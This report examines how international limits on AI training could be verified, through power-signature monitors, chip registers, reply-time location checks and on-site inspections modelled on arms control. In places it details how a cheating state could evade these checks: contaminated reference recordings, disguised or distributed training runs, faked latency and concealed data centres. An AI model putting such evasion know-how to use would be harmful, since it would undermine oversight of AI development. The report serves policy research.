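A verifier who records declared work on the prover's chips has to trust that the prover runs nothing else during the recording. If the prover secretly trains a model then, the check will treat training as normal. In Kimpson's tests, when training made up 7% of the windows that defined normal work, a later training run of the same kind was never flagged. Secret training during the recordings used to set the threshold can also cause the monitor to miss hidden training, because it raises the threshold above the scores that hidden training produces.

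Honest mistakes can do similar damage. When Kimpson left idling out of all the recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97% of idle time, which made the mistake obvious. When Kimpson left it out of only the recordings that defined normal work, but still used it to set the threshold, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. The monitor also raised no alarms on declared work, so from outside it seemed to be working and to have detected nothing.

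Kimpson suggests that inspectors witness the reference recording and make sure the prover cannot train during it. Kimpson also suggests recording on several days, because a reference made from about four minutes of a single run flagged 29% of the honest decode windows from other days. Inspectors would also occasionally run their own training to confirm that the monitor reacts. These test runs need to resemble the kind of cheating the verifier fears, because in one contaminated setup the monitor still caught more than 99% of ordinary training but completely missed a disguised run.

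Baker and colleagues would record the signatures on the verifier's own hardware, which the prover cannot corrupt. These recordings would have to match those from the prover's chips, and nobody has tested whether they do. Kimpson's results give some reason for doubt, because even recordings from the same chip did not carry over well from one day to the next. Arms inspectors face a similar problem when they compare a warhead with a template, because they must first establish that the template is a real warhead.

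### One false alarm per chip is too many

An alarm every 8.8 hours is a nuisance on one chip and unmanageable on 100,000. Each chip would raise 2.7 false alarms a day, and the site would raise about 270,000. A rate based on one event is also very uncertain, and the half hour of decode, which produced no alarms, tells a verifier even less:

| False-alarm rate (limits at 95% confidence) | Alarms per chip per day | Alarms per day at 100,000 chips |
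|---|---|---|
| One per 8.8 hours, as observed | 2.7 | 270,000 |
| Lowest rate consistent with that observation | 0.07 | 7,000 |
| Highest rate consistent with that observation | 15 | 1.5 million |
| Highest rate consistent with no alarms in half an hour of decode | 150 | 15 million |

If 320 of the 100,000 chips were secretly training a model, they could reach the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty in 90 days. Even if all 320 raised an alarm on the first day, only about one alarm in 850 would be genuine at the observed false-alarm rate. To get down to one false alarm a day across the site, the verifier would have to cut that rate by a factor of 270,000, to about one per chip every 270 years.

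Pooling alarms across chips could achieve much of this. If a false alarm lasts ten seconds, about 31 honest chips are in alarm at any moment, and a hidden run on 320 chips would add 320. A verifier who investigated only when 100 chips were in alarm at once would almost never investigate because of chance alone. But this calculation assumes that honest chips raise false alarms independently, and chips of the same type, running the same software in the same building, may not. On Kimpson's one chip, the check flagged 0.1% of idle windows on one day and 9% on the next. If a whole site drifted like that, thousands of idle chips would look suspicious together, and the 320 would be hard to pick out.

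The remaining alarms need follow-up checks that take few resources at first and become more intrusive. The verifier could begin by recomputing the declared work on trusted chips. Recomputing one minute of work for each of 270,000 alarms would keep about 190 chips busy, which is manageable at a site of that size. If this did not resolve an alarm, Baker and colleagues suggest asking the prover for an explanation, then conducting a focused investigation, and only later temporarily shutting down the cluster. Kimpson likens an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry but does not establish a violation.

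Testing a single chip cannot show that the false-alarm rate is low enough. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000 chip-days, a tester would need about 300,000 chip-days without a false alarm, and Kimpson's trial covered about a third of one chip-day. A site with 100,000 chips could provide the rest in three days, if its owner agreed and inspectors could be sure that all the work was as declared.

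### One meter for a whole site

A single meter on a data centre's power supply would produce one stream of readings instead of 100,000. Kimpson and colleagues designed a detector for such a meter and tested it on simulated data. It looks for the one-second rhythm of training, which is hard to detect because it drifts. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so an overheating processor or a congested cable can change the pace of the whole run. The detector tracks the drift with a method also used in sonar and in searches for gravitational waves.

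The meter would have to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With such a meter, the detector caught at least 96% of simulated training runs within five minutes when the operator made no attempt to hide them. Kimpson and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at 1% per five-minute window, so an honest site would still produce about three false alarms over the 288 windows in a day.

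To reduce that number, they combine the evidence from many windows. Each window receives a value *p*, which is roughly the share of 5,000 honest windows that look at least as suspicious. The verifier converts it into a factor:

> e = 1 / (2√p)

The verifier multiplies the factors from successive windows and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. For honest windows the factor averages about 1, so the product rarely grows. A window more suspicious than all 5,000 honest ones has a factor of about 35, and two in a row multiply to about 1,250, which is enough to raise an alarm after ten minutes. In theory, an honest site has at most a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated honest days, the test produced three false alarms. The theoretical limit assumes that honest windows are independent, which may not be true at a real site.

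The most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tried escaped this test on 13% of simulated days. For most of those runs, watching longer would not have helped. But in a trial with a 30-million-parameter model, the disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result, so a developer using it would have to hide almost twice as much work.

Small runs are a bigger problem for a site meter. In the simulations, the hidden run drew between 20% and 90% of the site's AI power, but the 320 chips in the example above would draw only about 0.3%. To raise their share to 20%, the verifier would need a separate meter for every 1,600 chips, or 63 meters, and even then the share would reach 20% only if the prover kept the whole run behind one meter. If the verifier applied the pooled test to every meter, the chance of any false alarm at an honest site would still be only about 6%.

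Sources other than training can also produce a regular rhythm in power use. Kimpson and colleagues found one in the power-management system of a single Nvidia A100, and servers that only process prompts may produce one too. Some data centres may install batteries to smooth their load on the electricity grid, which would hide the signal unless the meter sat between the batteries and the chips.

A more basic difficulty is that MIRI's draft allows training runs below its ceiling, and these produce the same rhythm in power use as banned runs. The detector can show that training is under way but reveals little about the size of the run. A verifier enforcing a cap would have to match each rhythm to a declared run or limit the size of runs by other means, such as restricting bandwidth.

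### From the laboratory to the data centre

The largest trial on real hardware used eight chips, and the trials with an outside sensor used one, whereas a frontier run uses thousands. A site meter relies on the power swings that occur when chips wait for one another, which a single chip does not reproduce. When Kimpson and colleagues ran continuous training on a single A100, its power draw changed by only about 0.4% with each cycle.

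Scaling up the signature check raises several problems. A commercial service runs many models under changing demand, and the verifier would have to record every kind of declared work, possibly again after each major software change. At the sampling rate Kimpson used, 100,000 sensors would produce about 3.5 petabytes of data a day, so the sensors would have to do most of the analysis themselves. One sensor could cover several chips, but Kimpson did not test that. The coil also missed the current that the chip drew through its slot in the server, so a verifier would have to measure that too.

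Provers may also object to the sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which outsiders used physical signals to recover the structure of AI models, some of their parameters and users' text. The slow readings that Rahman and Tajdari use reveal much less, but they come from the chip. A sensor that sent out only an alarm would protect the prover better, although both sides would have to inspect it.

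The workloads in these trials are also behind current practice. All three studies concentrated on ordinary training and fine-tuning, and none lists large-scale reinforcement learning among its workloads. Reinforcement learning includes so much inference that its power draw might look like that of a model serving customers for long stretches.

| Method | Furthest test | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using the verifier's current sensor | One H200 running 17 models | Shown on real hardware, on one chip |
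| Classifier using the chip's own readings | Nine types of chip, up to eight per server | Shown on real hardware, at small scale; tamper-resistant readings designed only |
| Signature check | One H200 running one small model | Shown on real hardware, on one chip |
| Meter for a whole site | Simulated power data | Designed only |

Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real training on several chips with an outside meter, but as of October 2026 they did not yet have the equipment. Data from a full-size site may be harder to get, because companies treat their power measurements as trade secrets.

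## Could enough chips stay hidden to train a banned model?

A verifier can use power sensors, network taps and recomputation only on chips it knows about, so a state could break a limit on training by using chips it had never declared. About 320 H100s are enough to reach 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, in 90 days. Epoch AI, a research organisation cited in *How to Catch a GPU*, counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. To rule out a hidden run on 320 of them by counting alone, a verifier could lose track of no more than one chip in 63,000.

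In that survey, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten split enforcement into three problems:

1. *Stopping new chips from leaving the system.* Every chip that a factory makes from now on has to end up at a monitored site.
2. *Finding hidden chips that already exist.* Owners should declare their chips when the agreement starts, and the verifier has to find the ones they leave out.
3. *Preventing misuse inside monitored sites.* The owner of a known chip must not be able to train a banned model on it.

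For each problem, Koopmanschap and Barten ask how low the limit can go before a policy stops working, a level they call the policy's *enforcement breaking point*. This level matters because governments may have to lower the limit as algorithms improve. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Tracking and monitoring deal with chips one at a time, so they work much the same whether a violation takes 100,000 chips or 100. A search depends on data centres looking different from other buildings, and small ones look much the same.

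### Following chips from the factory

Tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and also dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a few companies could therefore count nearly every frontier chip before anyone could hide it.

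Koopmanschap and Barten describe a scheme in which inspectors would follow each chip through testing, packaging and installation at a monitored data centre. Governments would normally refuse any transfer outside the system, and a factory that could not be tracked would have to stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically sufficient because, in the worst case, governments could halt the few factories that matter. They leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which might well decide the question.

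Chips are harder to follow once they leave the factory. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, by Bruna Avellar and Erich Grunewald, describes how Nvidia's chips reach customers. Some buyers deal directly with Nvidia, and others with server builders such as Dell or Super Micro. The rest buy from resellers. These are numerous small firms around the world, supplied by a few large distributors. Under American law, Nvidia is not responsible for what a reseller does with a chip unless Nvidia knows that the reseller plans to divert it. Avellar and Grunewald think it is impractical to follow every chip's paperwork, and suggest that auditors trace a random sample.

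A register of chips would also need a reliable way to remove dead ones. In a study that Avellar and Grunewald cite, operators of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, owners of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips would report about 91,000 failures a year, and a cheat could falsely report working chips as failed. Somebody would have to collect the chips reported as failed or watch their owners destroy them.

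Avellar and Grunewald also propose random return requests. The US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, would pick serial numbers from a register and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. The deadline leaves little time to bring a chip back from another country. If a customer with 100,000 chips had diverted 5% of them, 59 requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one diverted chip. If only 320 were missing, the agency would need about 935 requests for the same chance. Staff would also have to examine each chip closely, because a smuggler could put a requested chip's serial number on a different chip.

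### Timing a chip's reply

The verifier can also check a chip's location remotely, by measuring how long it takes to answer. A trusted computer in a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with an answer that only its secret key could produce. No signal can outrun light, which covers about 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre, so the reply time sets a limit on the distance:

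> maximum distance = reply time × 200,000 km per second ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because the signal has to travel to the chip and back. Suppose a chip answers a server in Singapore after 10 milliseconds. In that time light in fibre covers 2,000 km, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away. It could be in Malaysia, but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Replies to several servers narrow the area further, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

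A slow reply proves much less about a chip's location, because internet traffic often takes a roundabout route. A chip in the same city as the server might take 40 milliseconds to reply, and so might one in Shenzhen. An owner can therefore disguise a chip's location by delaying its replies, but cannot make the chip seem closer that way.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that a cheat could shorten the reply time with private fibre lines. This would fool a verifier who judged distance from ordinary internet speeds, which are well below the physical limit. A verifier who relied only on the limit would be safer, but would have to allow for radio links, because light travels about 50% faster through air than through fibre. A chip that replied in 10 milliseconds could then be up to 1,500 km away. A cheat could also avoid the need for a fast connection by extracting a chip's secret key and answering from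 a machine beside the landmark server, or by taking over the server and inventing the timings.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Researchers have built a rudimentary prototype for the H100. A chip must be running and connected to respond, so the method doesn't work on chips in storage or in a secret data centre with no outside connection. The verifier would know only that such a chip was missing and would have to look for it.

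Enforcing an export ban only requires knowing which country a chip is in, but enforcing a treaty that gathers chips into declared sites requires knowing which building. A server can place a chip within 50 km only if the chip's reply arrives within half a millisecond, so each site would need a server nearby.

### What export controls have shown

American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are the closest thing to a real trial of chip tracking, and the results so far are not encouraging. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, one of them an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the indictment alleges that inspectors were shown non-working replica servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, while the real ones were already in China.

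A Chinese-language report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026), citing NBC, valued the servers and technology in the case at $2.5 billion. At the prices Rahman uses, an H100 in a server costs about $41,000, so $2.5 billion would buy about 60,000 chips. A cluster of that size could reach MIRI's ceiling in half a day. The charges are unproven and the equipment may have included other hardware, so the chip count is only a rough estimate.

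Other cases may follow. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. Cases like these reveal little about the total number of smuggled chips, since they include only the smuggling that investigators have discovered.

Nvidia now has software that could help. Its Fleet Intelligence service went on general release in May 2026, free to owners of data-centre chips from the H100 generation onwards (Converge Digest, 2026). A small program that customers install on their servers sends Nvidia information about the chips and uses attestation to check them. The service was voluntary at first, and Tom's Hardware pointed out that this could limit its use against smugglers, who had no reason to install the program.

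On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence service (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The service covered just over 100,000 chips, about half a per cent of Epoch AI's worldwide total, which includes other makers' chips. Nvidia also plans to inspect chips in person after delivery. It has not disclosed what happens to a customer who refuses (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

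The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of chip tracking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December the last lawmaker whose consent it needed had agreed to put it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

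The two sides also disagreed about whether the technology was ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this. Three companies that wrote to Congress in support of the bill develop location technology, so both sides have an interest in the outcome.

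The March version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", and would let it choose which kind, with reply timing and periodic audits among the options. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that "periodic" need not mean unannounced, so a smuggler could have time to prepare. The wording does permit announced audits, though the department could still choose surprise visits.

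For a treaty, the bigger gap is that the bill covers only chips sent abroad. China would want the same evidence about data centres in Virginia and Texas, and no American law would provide it. Knowing where a chip is does not reveal who is using it, either. A Chinese company could rent chips that are legally in Malaysia. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule that Eastland describes as a first step towards blocking Chinese firms from using clusters that could train advanced models. (Location tracking also gives whoever runs it a map of other people's computers, which is a problem of its own.)

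### Chips made in China

A register that begins with TSMC and Nvidia misses chips from factories that do not report to it. Wasil and colleagues list local manufacture and the use of older chips as ways to evade detection through customs records. China is the obvious example because Huawei already makes AI chips. By Rahman's figures, its Ascend 910C is about 60% as fast as an H100, so the 384-chip system Huawei sells is equivalent to about 230 H100s. At 40% utilisation, one such system would reach MIRI's ceiling in about four months.

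Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory for frontier chips is too large and complex to hide today. But a government might be able to hide chips made in a known factory by falsifying its records, because outsiders do not know how many chips on each wafer are faulty. Suppose, for illustration, that a factory makes a million chips a year, including faulty ones. If 45% of them work but it reports 40%, it has 50,000 working chips that appear in no register. If each were as fast as a 910C, together they would match about 30,000 H100s, which could reach MIRI's ceiling in a day.

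This gap is more serious if China has not agreed to inspections. Inspectors stationed in a factory could count the working chips and watch staff destroy the faulty ones. Wasil and colleagues include factory inspections among their ten methods. Without access, outsiders would have to estimate production from purchases of machines and materials. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, so Chinese factories are still adding equipment.

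American policy may widen the gap. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, and by its latest earnings call it had stopped selling the H200 there. The fewer foreign chips China can buy, the larger the share of its computing that will run on chips it makes itself. Another bill in the defence package, the Match Act, would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, which might slow Chinese production but would not reveal how many chips China has.

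### Searching for chips that already exist

Even perfect tracking of new chips would miss those already in use. It would make the search easier, because the hidden stock could no longer grow, but that stock would shrink slowly. At the replacement rate in the supercomputing study, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would lose only about 45 a year.

Epoch AI's researchers used public information from company documents, permits and satellite images to locate facilities that house about 3 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 15%. They looked only for large, visible sites, so a broader search would find more. They also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but this does not reveal where the chips are. Of the other 4.5 million, they attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mixture of small companies and unknown owners.

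Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after more work, and treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That bound is not reassuring, because a million H100s could perform 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, about 3,000 times MIRI's ceiling. The chips almost certainly belong to many different owners, but the public figures are not enough to prove it.

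Satellites are the best tool for finding large sites, and a country can use them without the other's permission. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and usually removes its heat with rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, though its computers could fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside such a small building stands out.

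The evidence that satellite images can reveal data centres comes mainly from a program Joshua Clymer built to search for them. It found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level, the largest of which used 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their breaking point of 10,000 H100s rests on this single analysis, and add that intelligence agencies may do better than open research.

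Below 10 megawatts the outward signs soon disappear. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled machinery of the kind found on hospitals and supermarkets. One with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Whether it matters that a small site can stay hidden depends on the ceiling the verifier is enforcing. Of the four proposals in the survey that set a ceiling, MIRI's is the lowest. Another sets it at 10^25 FLOP and two set it at 10^27. At 40% utilisation, a single hidden site would need these times to reach each one:

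| H100s at the site | Outward signs without concealment | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very large power and cooling plant | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers | 3 days | 4 weeks | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Same equipment as a hospital | 4 weeks | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 100 | Ordinary air conditioning | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |

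Any single site small enough to avoid detection by satellite would take years to exceed a ceiling of 10^27. MIRI's ceiling is low enough that a site a tenth the size of the smallest that satellites can reliably find would exceed it in a month. A lower ceiling may be safer in other respects, but it requires the verifier to look for sites that nobody yet knows how to find.

A second way to search is to check electricity records for sites that draw power steadily day and night, as data centres do. Most commercial buildings use much less at night, but cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills and chip factories also draw power steadily. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some far larger than 10 megawatts. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide at between 335 and 1,325, though it probably undercounts those in China. A search for sites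 as small as 100 kilowatts would have to consider millions of ordinary businesses. A cheating government could also order utilities to falsify their records.

Deliberate concealment makes a site harder to find with either satellites or power records. A state could put a data centre underground and pump its heat into a lake, or build it inside a power station, where a large supply of electricity attracts no notice. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining the two methods because a site that escapes one may show up in the other, but an underground site with its own generators would escape both. Sensors that detect vibration from cooling equipment could help with buried sites, but they would have to be close by, so they are suited to confirming a suspicion. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although a site at the top of that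 range would be difficult to conceal.

### When the chips are spread out

In a 2026 simulation, Rahman found that training spread over many small sites could pass some proposed thresholds, at extra cost. Satellites and power records would be little help in finding such sites, so Rahman looks for measures that would make the operation more expensive and cause it to leave more evidence elsewhere.

One option is to change which clusters owners must register. Existing proposals define a cluster by speed alone, and MIRI sets the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents. But a group of chips also needs enough memory to hold the model it is training, and some chips have far more memory for their speed than the H100. Rahman would add a second threshold of 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Owners would have to register any cluster that exceeded either threshold.

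Rahman estimates that this rule would force a violator to run about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP model by roughly half. It would hardly affect ordinary users, because a research workstation with four to eight chips, or a standard server with 640 gigabytes, stays well under the limit. Evasion would still be possible, as Rahman says, but it would require more purchases, premises and staff, and any of the staff might reveal the operation.

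A register of chips makes it harder to hide training that is spread across several sites. Spreading the work out wastes computation, so the violator needs more chips than they would in a single data centre and must keep more of them off the register. If most chips also reported their location, a large group that stopped reporting would attract attention. However, many chips already in use cannot report their location, and an operator could mix them with newer ones.

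Financial records could reveal hidden chip purchases. The hardware for such an operation costs from millions to billions of dollars, and auditors could look for large orders split into small ones, much as banks look for customers who keep their deposits just under the reporting limit. Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks flag unusual purchases of AI hardware and that governments compare them with customs data. Buyers can hide behind shell companies, though a state that bought from its own factories and paid through its own banks would not need them. Financial records would therefore reveal little about a government's purchases unless the chips came from abroad.

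Rahman rates how well some of these measures would work against private groups and against states. The ratings are judgements, and nobody has tested the measures against a real attempt to hide a training run.

| Method | Rahman: private groups | Rahman: states | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Location software in use for some of Nvidia's chips; international register designed only |
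| Registration by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Designed only |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Designed only for training runs; in use for financial crime |
| Financial records | Not rated | Not rated | Designed only for AI; in use against money laundering |
| Satellite search | Not rated | Not rated | In use by researchers, for large sites |
| Electricity records | Not rated | Not rated | Designed only |

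### Inside the monitored sites

Koopmanschap and Barten assume that sensors, recomputation, on-chip checks, cameras and resident inspectors are together enough to prevent banned training at known sites. They did not test this. They are confident largely because, as a last resort, MIRI's draft has the operator switch off any chips that inspectors cannot verify.

Confirming that chips stay off is much easier than checking what they compute, and a lower limit on training does not make it harder. A lower limit does make it more expensive, because it brings more sites under control and more of their owners have ordinary customers who depend on them. In the hardest case, a treaty between the United States and China, each government would have to cut the power to its own laboratories when the checks failed. Koopmanschap and Barten do not work out how either could be sure that the other had done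 so.

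## What do inspectors and insiders add?

People on site can check with simple tools whether a rival has really switched off its chips. An inspector can see that a rack has no power, put a numbered seal on its door and return later to check the seal. People also notice things that sensors aren't designed to detect, such as a locked room missing from the floor plan, or an engineer who cannot explain what she worked on in March. But inspectors work slowly and depend on witnesses who may be afraid to talk. Wasil and colleagues sort verification methods partly by whether they require the suspected state's consent, and on-site inspections do require it.

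### A visit to a data centre

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, adapts the routines of nuclear inspectors to AI chips. Mauricio Baker, who later led the RAND paper on verifying AI agreements, offers the scheme as evidence that familiar methods could do the job and does not recommend it as policy. A team that followed it, and also used the operator's records, would work roughly like this:

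1. *Count the chips.* The inspectors compare the number in each server room with the declaration.
2. *Identify a sample.* They pick serial numbers at random from the register, and the operator has to produce those chips. The team examines some of them for signs of tampering.
3. *Compare the building with its plans.* IAEA inspectors do this at nuclear plants during construction and afterwards, to make sure there are no hidden rooms.
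4. *Watch the doors.* Colleagues check whatever leaves a room or the site during the visit, so that nobody can move undeclared servers out of the team's path.
5. *Check seals and cameras.* A broken seal or a gap in the recording means that the team has to count that area again.
6. *Review logs and question staff.* Inspectors compare the job records with other evidence, such as power readings, and ask operators to explain differences.

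Random sampling keeps the work manageable. Suppose the cluster of 10,000 H100s sits in 1,250 servers of eight chips each, and the operator has secretly moved out 320 of the chips, enough for a banned run. If the operator took 40 whole servers, inspectors who asked to see 90 servers at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. At ten minutes a server, that would take 15 hours. Taking one chip from each of 320 servers would be easier to detect, because inspectors would have almost the same chance of finding a missing chip by checking only ten servers.

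Hardware that is meant to stay off is even easier to check. At nuclear sites, the IAEA puts stored material in tamper-indicating containers or under cameras. If these show no sign of access, inspectors don't need to count the material again. The same method would work for sealed racks of chips. Inspectors have used all these routines on nuclear material or missiles, but the combined scheme for AI data centres exists only as a design.

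### Routine, continuous and challenge inspections

The IAEA times its routine inspections to discover missing material before a state could turn it into a bomb, which means visiting every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. It also makes randomly timed visits, usually with at least 24 hours' notice. The missile treaties between Washington and Moscow instead gave each side an annual quota, which ranged from 10 to 28 inspections.

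Applying the IAEA's rule to chips gives much shorter intervals between inspections. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach MIRI's ceiling in about three days, so a monthly visit would find broken seals up to four weeks after the model was finished. Monthly visits would be barely frequent enough for a site with 1,000 H100s, as would two visits a year for a site with 100. Live camera feeds to inspectors would help at the larger sites, but states worry about spying, and some nuclear arrangements have kept surveillance cameras from transmitting live.

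*Continuous inspection* closes the gap by keeping people on site. Under two of the missile treaties, teams of 30 monitors lived beside a few missile assembly plants on the other side's territory. They watched the fence and measured or X-rayed anything leaving through the gates that was large enough to hold a banned missile, but they never entered the plants. A later treaty, New START, dropped the practice, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

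Baker proposes that arrangement for chip factories, where it works well because inspectors at the gate could catch undeclared chips on their way out. It suits data centres less well, because someone could send a banned model out over a cable or carry it out on a small drive, so monitors would have to work inside. At the 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, a team of 30 at each would mean roughly 10,000 to 40,000 people, compared with the IAEA's 280 inspectors. This overstates the need, since many of those sites hold few AI chips, but it explains why researchers want devices to do most of the monitoring. Baker estimates that inspections would cost about as much as the IAEA's or less, assuming that chips already have mechanisms that record their use and inspectors only have to check the chips.

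*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", a form of continuous inspection that doesn't rely on monitoring devices. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They would have read-only access to messages, code, experiment logs and records of computing use, and could question employees and look at the hardware. AI systems could search the records for anything inspectors should examine more closely. Choussat and Khoja, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, think this could enforce rules that counting compute can't, such as a ban on letting AI systems do AI research by themselves, because inspectors would see what the work was for.

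A large advantage of the proposal is that it needs no new technology, since companies already keep most of these records. But the records belong to the prover, and a government that wanted to cheat could run a second, unrecorded project elsewhere with other staff. Choussat and Khoja answer that audits of chipmakers, satellite images and electricity data would make such a project difficult to conceal, but nobody can currently rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The inspectors would also learn the company's trade secrets, which Choussat and Khoja accept because, they argue, rival states can steal them anyway. Whole-Lab Inspection is therefore best suited to checking known laboratories, and so far it exists only as a design.

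A *challenge inspection* is a visit, prompted by suspicion, to a place the inspected state has not declared. It lets inspectors follow up a satellite image or a tip and collect evidence that other governments will believe. Under the IAEA's strongest agreements, inspectors can ask to see almost any location with 24 hours' notice.

That notice period works better for uranium than for chips. The 40 servers in the example above would fit in a lorry or two, and finding an empty, air-conditioned room would prove little. Challenge inspections for AI would need much shorter notice, and probably monitoring of the exits from the moment of the request. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on arms control and AI, also wants a rapid challenge process, so that a verifier can learn of a banned run before somebody has copied the finished model.

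### What arms control achieved

Governments have argued before about how many inspections are enough. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. They also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the talks on a full ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that required on-site inspections.

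According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from a seismologist. Scientists can say how small an explosion an instrument will miss, and engineers may one day be able to say the same about a hidden training run, but politicians must decide what chance of missing one is acceptable. Opponents of an agreement can then treat every imaginable trick as proof that nobody can verify it. In 1963 one such trick was to set off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which muffles the tremor. This was possible, but its practical value depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Daley expects the same dispute over compute limits, and adds that meeting each new demand for certainty requires more access, which makes the inspected state more afraid of espionage.

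Later treaties went much further than the 1963 talks. The first limits on long-range missiles, in 1972, relied on satellites and other remote means because the Soviet Union refused inspectors. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles of intermediate range and let each side inspect the other's bases, and START I extended inspections to long-range weapons in 1991. Inspectors simply counted and measured the missiles. Each side had to declare how many weapons it kept at each base, so a single visit could expose a false declaration, whereas a false national total would have been much harder to disprove.

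Baker finds only one allegation of serious secret cheating across the three treaties with extensive inspections. The United States accused Russia of developing a missile that the INF Treaty banned, about five years after the work began. American officials later said that Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles five years after the accusation, and Baker tentatively judges that the monitoring was adequate. Neither side is widely thought to have kept far more long-range weapons than it was allowed. (That also means nobody has tested the system against such an attempt.)

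The IAEA's record is much better at declared sites than at undeclared ones. No state has tried to divert a significant amount of nuclear material from a declared site under full inspection, and none has acquired a nuclear weapon while a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Yet seven parties without nuclear weapons pursued them. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities that the agency's ordinary inspections did not detect.

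Iraq came closest. Its secret programme operated in buildings next to the ones that inspectors visited, and outsiders discovered how far it had got only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991. The inspectors missed it partly because the negotiators who designed the system around 1970 meant it to check declared material. Baker collects several explanations from experts for this design: the negotiators assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report any secret plant, that most states could not build a whole fuel cycle alone, and that governments would never accept inspectors who could go anywhere.

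After 1991 the IAEA negotiated the Additional Protocol, which gives it access to undeclared places. More than half of the states concerned have accepted one, and the protocols have had no known major failure, though only Iran has seriously tested them. Inspectors still rely on tips. The IAEA has investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities in four countries. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the lead came mainly from national intelligence agencies, and in Iraq the agency was using special powers from the UN Security Council. Proving that nothing is hidden also takes a long time, and in 2021 the agency was still working on that question for 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol.

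A treaty that inspected only declared data centres would repeat the design that failed in Iraq. AI also lacks some features that later helped the IAEA. Uranium and plutonium are rare and give off radiation. Enrichment scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth. In Iran, such samples revealed undeclared work at three sites. Computation leaves no such particles, so an inspector who arrives late may find only ordinary hardware.

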